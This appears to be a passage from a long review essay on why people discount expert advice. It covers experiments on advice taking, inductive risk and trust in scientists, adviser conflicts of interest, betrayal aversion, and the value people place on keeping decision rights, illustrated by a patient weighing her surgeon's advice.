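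These averages can be misleading about individuals. An average of 39 per cent could mean that everyone moves 39 per cent of the way, or that 39 people in 100 switch to the adviser's answer and 61 ignore it. Soll and Larrick (2009) showed that people tend either to choose one of the two estimates or to average them, and that averaging is more effective. According to Himmelstein (2022), responses typically cluster at no movement, partial movement and complete movement. *When and Why Advice-Taking Strategies Differ*, by Helmer, Ventura and colleagues, is the largest analysis of this kind, covering over 100,000 observations from 49 studies. Compromise was the most common response overall, though in some studies more people ignored the advice than compromised, and relatively few adopted it outright.

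People rarely adopt advice in full, which is the response closest to deference. That is weak evidence that they wouldn't defer to a surgeon, because most of these advisers weren't surgeons, and people have good reason to compromise with an equal. According to *The effectiveness of imperfect weighting in advice taking*, choosing the best judge usually beats averaging only when there are enough data to identify that judge reliably.

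In *Advice Taking in Decision Making*, Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000) called the tendency to give one's own opinion more weight than advice egocentric discounting. They attribute it to people having more access to their own reasons than to an adviser's. A patient knows why she is afraid of surgery and what has helped her pain so far, but she knows only what the surgeon tells her of his thinking. If she weighs each opinion by the reasons she can find for it, hers will usually seem stronger. Consistent with this, Yaniv found that students who knew more about the historical events they were asked about discounted advice more, as they would if they could recall more evidence for their own answers.

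A rival explanation is that people discount advice because they are overconfident and think they are better judges than the adviser. *Judgmental aggregation strategies depend on whether the self is involved* (Soll and Mannes, 2011) compared how people combine two other people's estimates with how they revise their own. Participants received the same feedback about past accuracy both times. They averaged other people's estimates, but often ignored the advice when one of the estimates was their own. Participants also overrated their own ability, but they still discounted the advice after Soll and Mannes accounted for this. They discounted it no less when they could no longer see the cues they had used for their first estimate, which counts against the explanation that people discount advice because they can see the reasons for their own estimates but not for the adviser's.

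*Vigilant conservatism in evaluating communicated information* (Trouche, Johansson and colleagues, 2018) tested the explanation that people favour their own estimates because they remember the reasons for them. Participants estimated life expectancy in eight countries, then saw a reminder of each answer next to another participant's. For one or two of the countries, the "reminder" was a number they had never given, and the other person's answer was really their own. In the first experiment, the researchers excluded the 23 per cent of the 99 participants who said afterwards that they had noticed. If the explanation were right, the rest should have preferred the supposed advice. Instead, in all four experiments, participants favoured the number they believed was theirs. They might have made up new reasons for it on the spot, but they discounted the supposed advice no less when they had to answer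 quickly, which makes this less likely.

Neither account fully explains this. People seem to favour an opinion partly because they think of it as their own, and Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel (2012) found that this bias starts once they have formed one. People who saw others' estimates first used them with little bias. A patient who hears her surgeon's view early may therefore give it more weight than one who has already made up her mind. But these experiments asked for guesses about things like life expectancy in Russia, which hardly anyone has strong reasons for. After two years of pain, the patient has many reasons for what she thinks, and they may influence her more than the experiments suggest.

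### Difficulty and anxiety

If people discount advice because they are confident in their own answer, they should rely on advice more when they feel less sure. Bailey and colleagues cite a 2007 article by Francesca Gino and Don Moore as evidence that people take more advice when a decision is difficult. Gino, Alison Wood Brooks and Maurice Schweitzer reported in 2012 that anxiety leads people to seek and use advice. Gino's results need independent support because Harvard revoked her tenure in 2025 after an investigation found misconduct in other papers of hers. She denies the misconduct.

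The meta-analysis by Bailey and colleagues, which draws mostly on other researchers' data, offers some support for the idea that people rely more on advice when questions are harder. When participants knew nothing about the adviser's quality, they moved 55 per cent of the way towards the advice on subjective or uncertain questions, such as sales forecasts, and 35 per cent of the way on questions with a definite answer. Bailey and colleagues suggest that people may feel less knowledgeable than the adviser when the answer is uncertain, but also that they may see agreement as the only standard for such questions.

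Serious medical decisions are often difficult and frightening. If these findings carry over to them, we would expect patients to rely on a surgeon more when the decision is serious. But a frightened patient who does what her surgeon says may be responding to her fear or to how little she understands, rather than to the stakes themselves.

Researchers have much less evidence about stakes. Bonuses for accuracy had no independent effect in the meta-analysis, but people seemed to take more advice on weightier questions in the individual experiments. Participants moved 71 per cent of the way towards the advice in an experiment about buying a car, and 43 and 65 per cent in two about a career choice, but only 24 per cent in some experiments about coins and 16 per cent in one about distances. The car and career decisions were hypothetical, and participants earned no bonus for getting them right.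 These questions also had no definite answer, which could explain the difference even if their importance had no effect.

### Guarding against being misled

These explanations all concern how the person receiving advice thinks. Another starts with the adviser, who may be trying to mislead her. Dan Sperber and colleagues proposed in 2010 that humans have evolved ways of guarding against unreliable information from other people, which they called epistemic vigilance. One of those colleagues, Hugo Mercier, who also co-authored the experiments with swapped answers, developed the idea in his book *Not Born Yesterday* (2020). In their view, people favour their own belief over a conflicting claim unless they have reason to trust its source or hear a good argument for it.

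If vigilance exists to protect people from being misled, they should check a message more carefully when being misled would harm them more. This is probably the best psychological argument for expecting people to resist advice on serious matters.

Trouche and colleagues note that people give more weight to advisers who seem expert or trustworthy, and that they discount advice less when the two sides can exchange arguments. *Majority rules*, a review of how people respond when others agree, reports that even young children take account of whether an informant is competent and well-meaning. *Behavioural responses to advice contexts* argues that participants in experiments would earn more by taking more advice, but that discounting it makes more sense outside the laboratory, where trusting too readily can end very badly. *Decision-making for a social world* argues that evolution could easily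 correct this bias, so its survival suggests that it is useful.

The evidence that people become more vigilant when being misled would do more harm is much weaker. People in the swapped-answer experiments earned a flat $0.50, so a bad answer about life expectancy wouldn't have reduced their pay, yet they still discounted the advice. A habit that people show even when nothing is at stake can't by itself explain why they are more reluctant when the stakes are high. People also miss things that a good guard against deception would catch. According to *Majority rules*, they sometimes notice that agreeing sources depend on one another and sometimes overlook it completely. The reported effect of anxiety also fits the theory poorly, because one might expect anxious people to be more suspicious of advice, although a patient can be terrified of an operation without suspecting her surgeon of anything.

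People can check advice more carefully without rejecting it more often. A patient who questions her surgeon closely about a major operation, and asks how his previous patients have done, may end up more willing to follow his advice than she would have been about something minor.

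## The adviser's standards and interests

A patient can be sure that her surgeon has the skill her case requires and still have a good reason not to follow his advice. He may call an operation "safe" on weaker evidence than she would want, or gain from an operation that she doesn't need. More credentials wouldn't solve either problem, because neither comes from a lack of competence.

### How much evidence is enough

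Scientists and doctors are rarely certain, so before stating something as fact, they have to decide whether the evidence is strong enough. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that this decision depends on how bad a mistake would be. Someone checking that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient should demand much stronger evidence than someone checking that a batch of belt buckles isn't defective. Rudner also wondered how sure the Manhattan Project scientists had wanted to be that the first atomic bomb would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they had ever consciously considered the question. Philosophers call the danger of wrongly accepting or rejecting a claim "inductive risk".

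Suppose a man with a lung condition asks his doctor whether he can fly. She says "safe to fly" whenever she is at least 95 per cent sure that he will come to no harm. By the formula for the trust threshold, this standard suits a passenger for whom coming to harm would be 19 times as bad as the trip would be good. For this man it would be 99 times as bad, so he needs to be 99 per cent sure. If the doctor is 97 per cent sure, she will tell him that it is safe, and he will board a plane he should have avoided. Counting the value of the trip as 1, flying is worth

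0.97 × 1 − 0.03 × 99 = −2

to him on average, so he expects to lose twice what the trip is worth.

The doctor's standard can also be too strict. A woman who wants to fly to see her dying father may think that coming to harm would be only nine times as bad as the visit would be good. She then needs to be only 90 per cent sure that the flight is safe. If her doctor is 93 per cent sure but requires more certainty before calling it safe, the woman will stay at home when she should have gone.

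The doctor may estimate the medical risk perfectly in both cases. Her passengers make a mistake because when she says "safe", she combines her estimate of the danger with her opinion about how much danger is acceptable, and her training makes her an expert only on the danger.

This matters more in grave cases if experts use the same standard for everything. A statistics textbook that Rudner quotes lists three common significance levels, 5, 1 and 0.3 per cent, and says there is nothing sacred about them. (A significance level is how often a test would raise a false alarm if there were nothing to find, not the chance that a particular finding is false.) A fixed standard will be too lax for anyone whose possible loss is large enough compared with the possible gain. When an expert says only that something is safe, that person has reason to be warier than someone with less to lose. But he should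 respond by staying off the plane or asking the doctor how sure she is. The mismatch gives him no reason to think he can estimate the danger better than the expert can.

### Leaving the threshold to the client

The doctor could avoid the problem by saying "97 per cent" and letting the passenger decide whether that is enough. Rudner's critics argued that scientists should likewise work out how strongly the evidence supports a claim and let others decide whether to act on it. Rudner replied that a scientist who reports a probability of 97 per cent has accepted the claim that the probability is 97 per cent, and that accepting any claim requires judging how bad a mistake would be.

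This reply is not very convincing. The doctor can say that the true figure may be 96 or 98 per cent without deciding that the evidence for 97 is strong enough to rule the others out. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, agrees with critics that Rudner's argument is flawed but defends his conclusion for scientists who advise policymakers. Part of her case concerns the form in which scientists have to communicate their results. For example, an adviser who has to call a risk either "low" or "moderate" must decide where to put a borderline case, and may reasonably consider what will happen if people take the risk too lightly.

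A stronger reply is that value judgements affect the probability before anyone reports it. In *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science*, the philosopher Heather Douglas recounts how philosophers tried to keep values out of the justification of scientific claims and found they could not do so completely. In a 2000 article, she argued that scientists face inductive risk when they choose methods and interpret data, as well as when they draw a conclusion.

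Suppose 100 people had a particular operation at the surgeon's hospital. Of these, 72 did well, 8 did badly, and 20 never came back for their check-up. The success rate is 90 per cent if the surgeon leaves out the missing patients, but 72 per cent if he counts them as failures, since unhappy patients may go elsewhere. A patient who needs to be 80 per cent sure will accept the operation if she hears the higher figure and refuse it if she hears the lower one. The surgeon can honestly give either figure. He may well prefer the higher one if he mostly worries about denying people a useful operation, and he may prefer the lower one if he mostly worries about operating needlessly.

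He could tell her both figures, and in a case this simple he should. But he will have made many other choices like this, and the researchers whose studies he read will have made more, and he can't explain them all in a consultation. Asking for a probability therefore removes much of the problem, but the patient still has some reason to care whether the people who produced the number share her priorities.

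### Basic and enhanced trust

Irzik and Kurtulmus, in *What Is Epistemic Public Trust in Science?*, include this concern in their account of when the public has good reason to trust scientists. Their "basic trust" requires that scientists honestly report what they believe and that their claim comes from reliable research. The listener must take their word as a strong reason to believe the claim, though other evidence can outweigh it, and she must have good grounds for thinking that they are honest and the research is reliable. "Enhanced trust" adds two requirements for matters that affect public welfare. When choosing their methods, the scientists must have weighed the two kinds of error as she would, and she must have reason to believe that they did.

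In one example, a lecturer has two teaching assistants, each of whom reports catching a student cheating in an exam. The lecturer considers both assistants honest and competent, but is especially worried about accusing an innocent student. One assistant shares this worry, while the other is more concerned about letting a cheater get away. The lecturer has basic trust in both, but should be more willing to act on the report of the assistant who shares the worry.

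Irzik and Kurtulmus apply the distinction to the controversy over the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine in Britain. In 1998, the gastroenterologist Andrew Wakefield and his co-authors published a study of 12 patients suggesting that the vaccine could lead to autism. By the end of 2001, the medical consensus was that no evidence supported this, and the Medical Research Council had published a report for the public that listed its reviewers' credentials and possible conflicts of interest. Parents who made some effort could therefore find good grounds for basic trust in the scientists who rejected the link, even though about half the press stories gave Wakefield's claims equal space.

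Enhanced trust was harder to justify. If scientists wrongly announced that the vaccine caused autism, vaccination rates would fall and the whole population would be at greater risk of disease. If a single family wrongly believed it, their child would run only a small extra risk as long as most other families vaccinated. Parents also had more reason to fear wrongly believing the vaccine was safe, because their own child would suffer if it turned out to be harmful. Irzik and Kurtulmus had no data on how either group ranked these errors, but conjecture that scientists were more worried than parents about a false alarm. If so, they conclude, parents would not have been unreasonable to withhold enhanced trust.

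Parents could have withheld enhanced trust and still had good reason to vaccinate. People with different standards reach different decisions only when the evidence falls between those standards. The doctor who wants to be 95 per cent sure and the passenger who wants to be 99 per cent sure disagree when the probability is 97 per cent, but not when it is 99.9. By 2001, studies from Britain, the United States and Finland had failed to support a link between the vaccine and autism, so even a cautious parent could have accepted the scientists' conclusion.

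Irzik and Kurtulmuş suggest that scientists build enhanced trust by meeting panels of citizens to discuss which errors worry the citizens. They admit that this will work poorly if members of the public disagree with each other. Kurtulmuş's separate paper *Trust in Science in Light of the Role of Values in Science* reviews several approaches to the problem and finds none of them a complete solution. A patient with her own surgeon is in a better position than a citizen listening to a health ministry, because she can tell him that she dreads a failed operation more than another year of pain, and he can take that into account.

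### An adviser with something to gain

Wakefield did not disclose that he was involved in a patent application for a new measles vaccine, or that he had been paid substantial sums to investigate the supposed link in support of a lawsuit against vaccine manufacturers. Irzik and Kurtulmus also report that he manipulated his patients' data. An adviser like this may know what the listener needs to hear but tell her something else.

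Suppose that a surgeon is right 85 per cent of the time when he is trying to help, and that his patient would be right 70 per cent of the time by herself. Let e be the probability that he puts his own interests ahead of hers, and count his advice as wrong whenever he does. She should stop relying on him if

0.85 × (1 − e) < 0.70, which is the same as e > 1 − 0.70/0.85, or about 0.18.

She could therefore do better to follow her surgeon even if she thinks that one surgeon in six exploits his patients. A patient who knows less should follow her surgeon even when exploitation is more likely. If she would be right only half the time on her own, she should follow him unless the chance of exploitation is above 41 per cent.

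These limits depend on how the adviser exploits the client. A surgeon who recommends an operation to everyone because each one earns him a fee is still right about the patients who need it. If half of his patients need it, the patient who is right 70 per cent of the time should follow him as long as the chance that he recommends it to everyone is below 43 per cent. But exploitation may do more damage than an honest mistake. If it does twice as much, the limit falls from 18 to 8 per cent.

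None of these limits changes when the stakes rise, but the chance of exploitation might. Suppose a financial adviser earns a 3 per cent commission on whatever his client buys. He makes £30 if she invests £1,000 and £3,000 if she invests £100,000. If there is a 5 per cent chance that he would mislead her for £30, his advice on the small investment is right about 81 per cent of the time, and she should take it. If that chance rises to 25 per cent when he stands to make £3,000, his advice is right only 64 per cent of the time, and she should decide for herself. She would then be right to grow more reluctant to rely on him as the stakes rise.

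An adviser doesn't always gain more when the client has more at stake. A surgeon may earn the same fee for operating on a professional dancer as on an office worker, though the dancer has more to lose. He may also have more to fear from harming the dancer, if she is more likely to sue. A client who wants to know whether a serious decision makes her adviser less trustworthy should ask how he is paid and what would happen to him if he misled her.

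### The extra cost of betrayal

People often think a client who loses money to a dishonest adviser is worse off than one who loses the same amount by bad luck, a difference the calculation so far leaves out. In *Trust, risk and betrayal*, Bohnet and Zeckhauser (2004) had participants choose between a certain $10 and an uncertain payoff of $15 or $8. In a trust game, a second participant decided the payoff, and could either give both players $15 or keep $22 and leave the first player with $8. In a matched gamble, a draw from an urn decided the payoff, and a passive second person received the same amounts as in the trust game. Another group played the gamble alone.

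The researchers asked each participant for the lowest probability of getting $15 at which they would take the risky option over a safe $10. Someone who cared only about the average payoff would say 0.29, since there was $2 to lose and $5 to gain. The average answer was 0.32 in the matched gamble and 0.37 in the solitary one, but 0.54 in the trust game. A participant who gave the average trust-game answer would have turned down an even chance of getting $15, although the risky option was then worth $11.50 on average.

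These answers can be used to estimate the dollar value of avoiding betrayal. If a participant's lowest acceptable probability is m and she is otherwise indifferent to risk, she treats the bad outcome as though it were worth (10 − 15m)/(1 − m) dollars, which is $7.65 in the matched gamble and $4.13 in the trust game. If betrayal explains the whole difference, receiving $8 from someone who had kept $22 felt about $3.50 worse than drawing $8 from an urn.

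A dislike of betrayal may not explain the difference between the trust game and the matched gamble. Only 31 students decided in the trust game and 29 in the matched gamble, and Bohnet and Zeckhauser acknowledge that people who dislike giving up control would answer the same way. They think betrayal is the better explanation because, in other experiments, employers pay to punish workers who have let them down, which a dislike of losing control would not explain. *What you don't know won't hurt you*, a later laboratory study, points out that other factors, such as loss aversion, could also have contributed to the differences in past experiments.

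In *Betrayal Aversion*, Bohnet, Greig and colleagues ran a similar comparison in Brazil, China, Oman, Switzerland, Turkey and the United States, and again found that people generally demanded a higher probability of a good result when a person decided the outcome than when chance did. However, if Dunning, Schlösser and Fetchenhauer are right that people trust others partly because they feel they should, some people ought to accept a risk from a person that they would refuse from a lottery. Both betrayal aversion and this sense of obligation could be at work, and their relative strength could depend on how the experimenter puts the question.

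Betrayal aversion can lead people to choose the more dangerous option. *Safety First?*, by Koehler and Gershoff, reports five experiments on safety products that can themselves cause harm, with groups of between 120 and 246 volunteers, according to Time. Newsday describes a choice between two cars. In a serious accident, drivers of the first had a 2 per cent chance of dying, while drivers of the second had a 1 per cent chance, plus a 0.01 per cent chance that the air bag would kill them. Most people chose the first car, although 200 drivers would die in 10,000 serious accidents, compared with 101 in the second. When the researchers attributed the extra 0.01 per cent to something other than the air bag, most people chose the safer car. In 2003, the same researchers had reported similar choices about air bags, smoke alarms and vaccines.

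All of these choices were hypothetical, and nobody had to drive either car. Still, the reaction seems to depend on how vividly people imagine the betrayal. Participants were more willing to choose the safer product when deciding for someone else, or when the researchers showed them the risks in pictures. A patient fixated on a small chance that a treatment will harm her might therefore ask what she would choose for her sister.

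Legal scholar Cass Sunstein has argued that moral rules of thumb often lead people astray. Koehler and Gershoff (2005), in *betrayal aversion is reasonable*, accept that people use such rules but disagree with him about cases that involve a risk of betrayal. Their position is easier to defend when the possible betrayer is a person than when it is an air bag. Advisers have a reason to behave well if they know that clients will leave anyone they suspect. Aimone and Houser (2011), in *Beneficial Betrayal Aversion*, found more reciprocity and more profitable exchange in groups that included betrayal-averse people than in groups without them. An air bag doesn't respond to incentives, so a buyer who rejects it takes on extra danger and deters nobody except perhaps the manufacturer.

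For the woman with back pain, betrayal aversion matters only if she suspects her surgeon of putting himself first. An honest mistake made while trying to help her wouldn't be a betrayal. Betrayal aversion also doesn't necessarily make people more reluctant as the stakes rise. If betrayal always felt $3.50 worse than bad luck, it would raise the acceptable probability by less than half a percentage point in a game where every payoff was 100 times larger. Like the control premium, the aversion would have to grow faster than the payoffs to make people warier of larger decisions. Bohnet and Zeckhauser used only one set of payoffs, so they couldn't test whether it does.

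### When more money is at stake

Trust games that vary the amount of money bear more directly on this, but their results conflict. In Johansson-Stenman and colleagues' game in Bangladesh, players sent a smaller share as the sums grew. *Trust building among strangers* reports that participants in another experiment trusted more as the stakes rose and were also more trustworthy, which surprised the researchers.

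People may send a smaller share of a larger sum without being less trusting. A player who sends half of $10 and 30 per cent of $1,000 risks $5 the first time and $300 the second. People also send money for reasons other than trust. Johansson-Stenman, Mahmud and Martinsson (2013) compared what villagers sent with their answers to survey questions in *Trust, trust games and stated trust*. The amounts were correlated with how much people said they trusted others in general, but players' motives, including need, also helped to explain the differences in what they sent.

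An experiment in which one player advises another comes closer to the patient's position, because the player who receives the advice can't simply keep her money. In *Large Stakes and Little Honesty?*, Leibbrandt, Maitra and Neelim (2017) paired people from different Bangladeshi villages, who communicated by mobile phone. Each pair had two options for dividing a sum of money. One split it equally, and the other gave the adviser more, usually 90 or 100 per cent. Only the adviser knew the payoffs. The adviser told the other player which option would earn that player more, and the other player had to pick one. The sum was 100 taka in the ordinary version, a little more than a day's income, and 10,000 taka in the high-stakes version, about six months' income.

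The advisers told the truth 66 per cent of the time in the ordinary version and 47 per cent of the time in the high-stakes version. But the ordinary version included some games in which lying earned the adviser only a little more. Without those games, the fall was from 63 to 47 per cent, which could more easily be due to chance. To measure temptation, Chris Snijders and Gideon Keren, whose work Bohnet and Zeckhauser discuss, take the second player's gain from betraying the first and divide it by the difference between the two players' payoffs after the betrayal. Multiplying every payoff by 100 leaves this ratio unchanged, so by their measure the larger sums were no more tempting.

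A player who guessed would pick the better option half the time, so the advice was worth following in the ordinary version but probably not in the high-stakes one. Players followed it 56 per cent of the time in the ordinary version and 43 per cent in the high-stakes one. Only 30 people played the high-stakes version, so this difference could easily be due to chance.

When more money was at stake, the players expected more advisers to tell the truth, but fewer did. The players thought that 45 per cent of advisers were truthful in the ordinary version and 65 per cent in the high-stakes version. The actual figures were 66 per cent and 47 per cent. If the players really did become more reluctant to follow advice in the high-stakes version, it wasn't because they expected more advisers to lie.

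## The wish to keep control

A patient who trusts both her surgeon's skill and his motives may still want to decide for herself whether to have the operation. She may expect a better result if she decides, which economists call the instrumental value of a decision, or she may want the decision to be hers for its own sake, which they call its intrinsic value. Seeing her overrule the surgeon doesn't show which one mattered to her. To measure the intrinsic value, a researcher has to find out what the decision is worth to her in results, and then see whether she keeps it even when offered more than that to give it up.

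### Pricing the decision

*The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights* (Bartling, Fehr and Herz, 2013) uses a game with two players, a principal and an agent. The player who holds the decision right chooses one of two projects and an effort level, which is also the percentage chance that the project succeeds. Only that player pays for the effort, in points. In one of the game's ten versions, the principal earns 220 points if her preferred project succeeds, 190 if the agent's does, and 100 if the project fails. An effort of 60 costs 36 points.

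The principal starts with the right to decide. Without knowing what effort the agent has chosen, she states the minimum effort she would require before letting him decide. If his effort reaches her minimum, he decides. Otherwise, she keeps the decision, and her own choice of project and effort applies. She has no reason to misstate her minimum, because she may keep a decision she would rather have handed over if she sets it too high, or lose one she would rather have kept if she sets it too low.

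Suppose she cares only about her average earnings. Her best effort is 60, which earns her

0.6 × 220 + 0.4 × 100 − 36 = 136 points.

If the agent decides and chooses an effort of 40, she earns 0.4 × 190 + 0.6 × 100, which is also 136, because he pays for the effort. The minimum effort she requires should therefore be 40. If she asks for 60, she requires 154 points to let him decide, and would rather keep her 136 than accept 153 from an agent who chose 59.

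A principal may set a high minimum because she dislikes risk or cares how much the agent earns, rather than because she values control. To separate these motives, Bartling and colleagues turned each principal's choices into two lotteries. The control lottery had the payoffs and chances she would face if she kept the decision. The delegation lottery had those she would face if the agent only just met her minimum and chose his own favourite project. By setting that minimum, she had shown that she found the two equally attractive in the game. Later, she saw both lotteries among 20 in random order, with no hint of where they came from, and stated the smallest certain sum she would accept in place of each. Her feelings about risk and other people's earnings should affect her answers in both parts, so if she now values the delegation lottery more, the difference is what she was willing to give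 up to keep control.

On average, the 69 principals valued the delegation lotteries 16.7 per cent more than the control lotteries, and 83 per cent of them valued the delegation lotteries more. The gap in expected earnings was 7.1 per cent.

Buffat, Praxmarer and Sutter (2020), in *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, repeated the experiment with 210 participants and found an average premium of 17.0 per cent for individuals. Pairs of principals who had to agree on every choice had an average premium of 17.6 per cent. The premium was 8.6 per cent in the 21 of 30 pairs where both members were content with how they had reached their decisions, and 38.7 per cent in the nine where at least one member had felt excluded or given up. Nine pairs are too few for a firm conclusion, but they suggest that people who quarrel over a decision may be especially unwilling to let an outsider make it.

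### Larger stakes and shared interests

Five versions of the game were copies of the other five with every payoff and cost doubled. The value that principals placed on the decision roughly doubled too, rising by 18.6 points. Buffat and colleagues report that their main results held at both levels. At least over this range, then, the premium grows with the stakes rather than staying a small fixed sum that people would stop noticing in larger decisions.

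More surprisingly, principals placed the least value on making the decision themselves in the versions where their interests differed most from the agent's. They valued it more when the two disagreed only a little about the projects, or when both projects paid the same. Conflict does give the principal a good reason to keep the decision, since the agent will choose the project she likes less, but the method is designed to subtract the value of getting a better result. Bartling and colleagues suggest that people enjoy making a decision that also benefits someone else, and enjoy it less when it comes at the other person's expense.

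That explanation doesn't fit a patient very well, because she isn't choosing on her surgeon's behalf. Still, the finding counts against the idea that shared interests are enough to make people give up control. If a surgeon convinces his patient that he wants exactly what she wants, she has a better reason to defer to him, but she may want to decide just as much as before.

### Betting on oneself

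The principal in this game needs no knowledge or skill, whereas a patient who overrules her surgeon is relying on her own judgement over his. Owens, Grossman and Fackler (2014) studied a situation closer to the patient's by having participants bet on either their own answer to a quiz question or a partner's. They also asked participants how likely each answer was to be right. Based on those estimates, participants would have maximised their expected earnings by betting on themselves about 56 per cent of the time, but they did so about 65 per cent of the time. They gave up between 8 and 15 per cent of their expected earnings to bet on themselves.

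Bobadilla-Suarez, Sunstein and Sharot (2017) let people choose for themselves or delegate to a computer, sometimes to win money and sometimes to avoid losing it. They estimated how well the computer had to perform before each participant was as likely to delegate as to choose. They compared this with the level at which delegating became financially worthwhile, correcting for how accurate the participant thought she was. People chose for themselves too often for both gains and losses, and the gap between the two levels was similar in each case. But with samples of only 26 and 25 participants, the experiments could easily have missed a real difference between gains and losses.

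People who bet on their own answer may want the pleasure of betting on their own success, which is narrower than a wish for control. In *Belief Elicitation When More Than Money Matters*, Benoit, Dubra and Romagnoli found that participants liked betting on their own performance when the bet paid if they did well, but disliked it when the bet paid if they did badly, even though both bets depended on them equally. That pleasure may explain part of the premium in the quiz experiment. A patient who thinks she understands her own back better than any surgeon might feel something similar, but one who finds the subject baffling probably wouldn't.

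### Choosing between equally good options

In a doctoral thesis, *On the economic value of decision rights*, Meemann (2023) offered people a choice that could not improve their results. The 107 participants first saw several pairs of lotteries and, for each pair, stated the chance of winning that would make one lottery as good to them as the other. They later saw the same pairs with those chances filled in, and could offer up to 20 points, each worth five euro cents, for the right to choose which lottery to play. Anyone who cared only about results should have offered nothing, because the two lotteries were equally good to them.

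Participants offered something 52 per cent of the time, and the average offer was 5.5 points, or 6.6 per cent of the lotteries' average payout. Only 6 per cent of participants paid every time and 11 per cent never did, so for most people the wish to choose depended on the circumstances. People who believed they controlled their own lives offered more, and those who thought chance or powerful people were in control offered less.

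Among the 95 people who paid at least once, the size of the payoffs had the largest effect on offers. Doubling the payoffs raised the average offer from 4.62 to 7.72 points. Higher risk raised it from 5.77 to 6.57. Meemann uses "risk" to mean how much the two lotteries differed in the spread of their outcomes. The effect of risk was clear only for losses, where the average offer rose from 5.21 to 6.63. People offered slightly more to choose between gains than between losses (6.42 points against 5.92), but that difference could easily be due to chance.

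The result for stakes is harder to interpret in the rounds with losses, where participants received 250 points and then lost some of them. As with gains, the "high-stakes" lotteries had twice the gap between their best and worst outcomes, but the losses were smaller. One lottery took away 180 or 230 points in the low-stakes version and 110 or 210 in the high-stakes version. Participants may have offered more because more depended on the lottery, or because the losses looked less alarming. Meemann prefers the second explanation, which implies that people become less keen to choose as the possible losses grow.

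The offers may also have been rough guesses. In two extra rounds, Meemann made one lottery worse than the other, so choosing well was worth something. The average offer hardly changed. Meemann takes this to show that results had little effect on what people paid, but it could also mean that they named a sum that felt reasonable without working out what the choice was worth.

### Overconfidence, illusion and interference

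If people overrate their own accuracy, they will keep too many decisions even if they care only about results. The experiments by Bartling and colleagues and by Meemann rule out overconfidence as an explanation because they require no skill and the participants know the chances. In the quiz and computer experiments, people could well be overconfident. The researchers asked participants how accurate they thought they were and adjusted for their answers, which works only as well as people can report their own beliefs.

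People may also think a good outcome is more likely if they are personally involved, even when their involvement makes no difference. Psychologists call this the illusion of control. Sloof and von Siemens (2014) tested it in *Illusion of Control and the Pursuit of Authority* by selling participants the right to choose between two tasks with no information to guide them. Participants paid about 8 per cent of their average earnings for this useless right, according to Meemann. In the published version, Sloof and von Siemens (2017) report that people paid more if they believed that choosing for themselves would make their preferred outcome more likely.

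This illusion probably explains little of the control premium that Bartling and colleagues found. Dice settled the outcomes at the end of their experiment, and participants could pay to roll them personally. But 91 per cent of the principals would pay nothing, and those who would pay did not have noticeably higher control premiums. By contrast, when rolling was free in a 2009 experiment by Nathanael Fast and colleagues, 73 per cent chose to roll their own dice. In Meemann's experiment, the illusion was only weakly related to the offers, and only for gains. Meemann suggests that the illusion may require people to prefer one of the options, as Sloof and von Siemens's participants did but hers did not. Patients usually do prefer one outcome, so the illusion may affect them more than it affected people choosing between two equally good lotteries.

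A dislike of interference is harder to separate from a wish for control. Someone may hold on to a decision because she likes making it, or because she dislikes someone else making it. Bartling and colleagues measured the two together and say they can't separate them with their experiment. Meemann tried to separate them by varying who would choose if the participant didn't buy the right to choose. The table shows the average offers, in points.

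| Who chooses otherwise | Gains | Losses |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | 6.50 | 4.46 |
| Another participant | 5.85 | 5.94 |
| Another participant, whose attitude to risk is known | 6.90 | 7.46 |

When people stood to gain, they offered about as much to take the choice from another person as from chance, which suggests they wanted to choose for themselves. When they stood to lose, they offered more to take it from another person than from chance. Telling them about that person's attitude to risk seemed to raise their offers further, but the evidence for this is weak.

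Researchers disagree about how much interference matters. Ferreira, Hanaki and Tarroux (2020) replaced the agent in Bartling and colleagues' game with a computer program and concluded that people mainly wanted to rely on themselves. Neri and Rommeswinkel (2017) used a different game and concluded that people mainly wanted to keep others from interfering. Someone who only dislikes other people's interference should be fairly happy to let an AI system decide, but someone who wants to make the decision herself would object to the AI as much as to the surgeon. The premium that Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues found when the alternative was a computer suggests that at least some people want to make the decision themselves.

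### Whether the premium grows fast enough

In all of these experiments, people give up money to stay in charge, and overconfidence and the illusion of control don't fully explain why. This willingness could help explain why patients and investors sometimes overrule better-qualified advisers. But it would explain why they do so more often as the stakes rise only if the amount they will give up for control grows faster than the stakes.

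None of the experiments found that the premium people place on control grows faster than the stakes. In Bartling and colleagues' game, the premium roughly doubled when the payoffs doubled. At both levels it was roughly 14 per cent of the difference between what the principal earned if her preferred project succeeded and what she earned if it failed. Suppose, as before, that a patient would lose 15 per cent of the stakes by overruling her surgeon. A patient with the average premium would just about let him decide, and one who cared slightly more about control would overrule him, whatever the size of the decision.

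In Meemann's figures, the average offer grew more slowly than the stakes, rising by 67 per cent when the payoffs doubled. This may understate the growth, because participants could not offer more than 20 points, and using the same scale from 0 to 20 at both payoff levels may have made their answers more similar.

All of these sums are small. In the high-stakes versions of Bartling and colleagues' game, success was worth on average about 16 Swiss francs more than failure, and only one of the ten rounds counted for payment. Meemann's high-stakes lotteries had at most €8 between their best and worst outcomes. Doubling such amounts, for example from €4 to €8, reveals very little about what people would do when thousands of times more is at stake. Suppose someone would give up £1.40 to control a decision with £10 at stake. If that amount grows in proportion to the stakes, she would give up £14,000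 when £100,000 is at stake, which is close to the £15,000 that overruling the surgeon would cost her on average. If it grows by 67 per cent each time the stakes double, she would give up only about £1,300 and should let him decide.

The wish for control may also work differently when the decision concerns someone's own body. People may feel that an operation is theirs to accept or refuse in a way that a lottery is not, and this feeling could grow with the seriousness of the operation faster than any premium people pay for control in the laboratory grows with the money at stake. Experiments with small cash payments can't test this. Meemann's results for losses are perhaps the closest to a patient's fear of a bad outcome, and they suggest a weaker wish for control. When chance would otherwise choose, people offered about a third less to make the choice themselves when facing losses than when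 facing gains.

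## Responsibility, regret and blame

The woman with back pain may also be afraid of being at fault. If she refuses the operation and gets worse, she will have only herself to blame, whereas if she follows her surgeon's advice and gets worse, she can at least partly blame him. This fear can make people want to give away a decision they would otherwise prefer to keep.

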